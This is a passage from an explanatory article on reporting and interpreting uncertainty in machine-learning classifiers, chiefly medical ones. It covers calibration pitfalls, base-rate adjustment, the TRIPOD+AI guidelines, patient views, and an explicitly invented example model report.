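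The test also differs from clinical use. Half of the test images had bad outlines, which Yan and colleagues made by shifting, shrinking, enlarging or roughening approved ones by up to about two pixels. Judging from the reported figures, the model wrongly flagged about 16% of the acceptable prostate outlines. If only one outline in 20 were bad, about three quarters of its "revision required" labels would be false alarms. Clinicians would have to deal with these as well as the 3.2% referred for uncertainty.

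### What studies and guidelines report

Studies report uncertainty in such different ways that their results are hard to combine. Loftus, Shickel and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare*, reviewed 30 studies, 24 of them on medical images. Monte Carlo dropout was the most common method, but some studies reported a variance, others an entropy, and others a map of uncertain pixels, which ruled out a meta-analysis. Loftus and colleagues also found that researchers rarely used uncertainty to build trust among clinicians or patients, although that is one of the main arguments for measuring it.

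A single summary number can mislead readers, as an example from astronomy shows. *Probabilistic learning for pulsar classification* (Andrianomena, 2022) compared a deep kernel with a deep Gaussian process at distinguishing pulsars (rotating neutron stars) from radio interference. The median entropy was 0.046 nats for the deep kernel and 0.114 for the deep Gaussian process, equivalent to confidences of about 0.99 and 0.98. The average gap between the error rate and the entropy, which the paper used to measure calibration, was 4.9% for the deep kernel and 12.7% for the deep Gaussian process.

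An error rate and an entropy are on different scales, though. A perfectly calibrated model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.9 is wrong 10% of the time, but its entropy is 0.325 nats, so its gap would be 22.5%. The results therefore don't show which model's probabilities are better calibrated. They are also based on very few mistakes, about 12 for the deep kernel and 17 for the deep Gaussian process, in a test set of 398.

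Half of those test examples were pulsars, compared with one in 50 in the original data, so the probabilities need adjusting before a reader applies them to the original data. If a calibrated model gives a candidate a probability of 0.9 when half the examples are pulsars, the odds are 9 to 1. With one pulsar for every 49 other signals, the odds become 9 to 49, a probability of about 0.16.

Reporting guidelines should make such problems easier to spot. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or evaluate clinical prediction models, whether they use regression or machine learning. It replaced a 2015 version written mainly for regression. According to the 2024 glossary, calibration is best assessed with a smoothed plot of observed outcomes against estimated risks.

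Readers of a Bayesian classifier's results also need some details that are easy to omit. One is the number of samples, which affects both the mean and the epistemic score. In the ten-network example, the mean of 0.30 has a sampling error of about 0.04, so another ten draws could easily put it below the treatment threshold. Readers also need the prior, which largely determines the spread where data are scarce, and a list of which weights are random, which shows what uncertainty the model leaves out. Every interval needs a label to show whether it reflects disagreement between models or the limited size of the test set. Riley and colleagues add that a published model should come with whatever others need to reproduce its uncertainty, such as all 1,000 bootstrap models. For a Bayesian network, that would be the sampled weights or the fitted posterior.

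There is less evidence about how people respond to these numbers. Riley and colleagues consulted patient groups, whose members generally wanted to know the uncertainty in their own predictions. One member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant's estimate of a 70% chance of survival and said that an interval might have led to different treatment, but acknowledged that some patients wouldn't want the information. An international group that sets standards for patient decision aids advises caution because such uncertainty can be distressing and hard to understand. A 2007 review by Politi and colleagues found that patients' and doctors' reactions may depend on their personal characteristics and on how the uncertainty is presented.

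These are mostly opinions and general findings about medical uncertainty, and they don't show whether clinicians make better decisions when a model displays an interval. Riley and colleagues therefore want uncertainty calculated for every model, but they think whether to show it to patients should depend on the person and the decision. The decision analysis supports that distinction. An interval may be of little use to a patient with only one treatment option, but a doctor deciding whether to order another test may need it.

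### A model report

The figures in this example are invented. The costs are those of the treatment example, and the report first describes one prediction:

> The estimated risk of the event within a year is 0.30. Among 100 patients with this estimate, about 30 would have the event. The estimate is the average over 400 draws of the output layer's weights, with a sampling error of 0.006. In 95% of the draws the risk is between 0.10 and 0.56, and in 37% it is below the treatment threshold of 0.25. This range covers only doubt about the output layer, not doubt about the learned features, the choice of model or differences between hospitals. If the doctor has to choose now, treatment has the lower expected loss. Resolving the disagreement between draws would reduce the expected loss by about 0.03, on a scale where an untreated event has a loss of 1. The system refers patients when this reduction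 is at least 0.02, so it recommends a second opinion.

The second part describes the test set:

> The test set contains 2,000 patients from a hospital that supplied no training data. Of these, 400 (20%) had the event. The output weights had a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, chosen before testing. The log loss was 0.37 nats, with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 0.40 that reflects the limited number of test patients. It was 0.38 for the same network with temperature scaling and 0.50 for a forecast of 0.20 for everyone. Of the 200 patients with estimates between 0.25 and 0.35, 64 had the event (32%, with a 95% interval of 26% to 39%). The system referred 300 patients, recommended treatment for 500 and no treatment for 1,200. Of those 1,200, 72 (6%) had the event.
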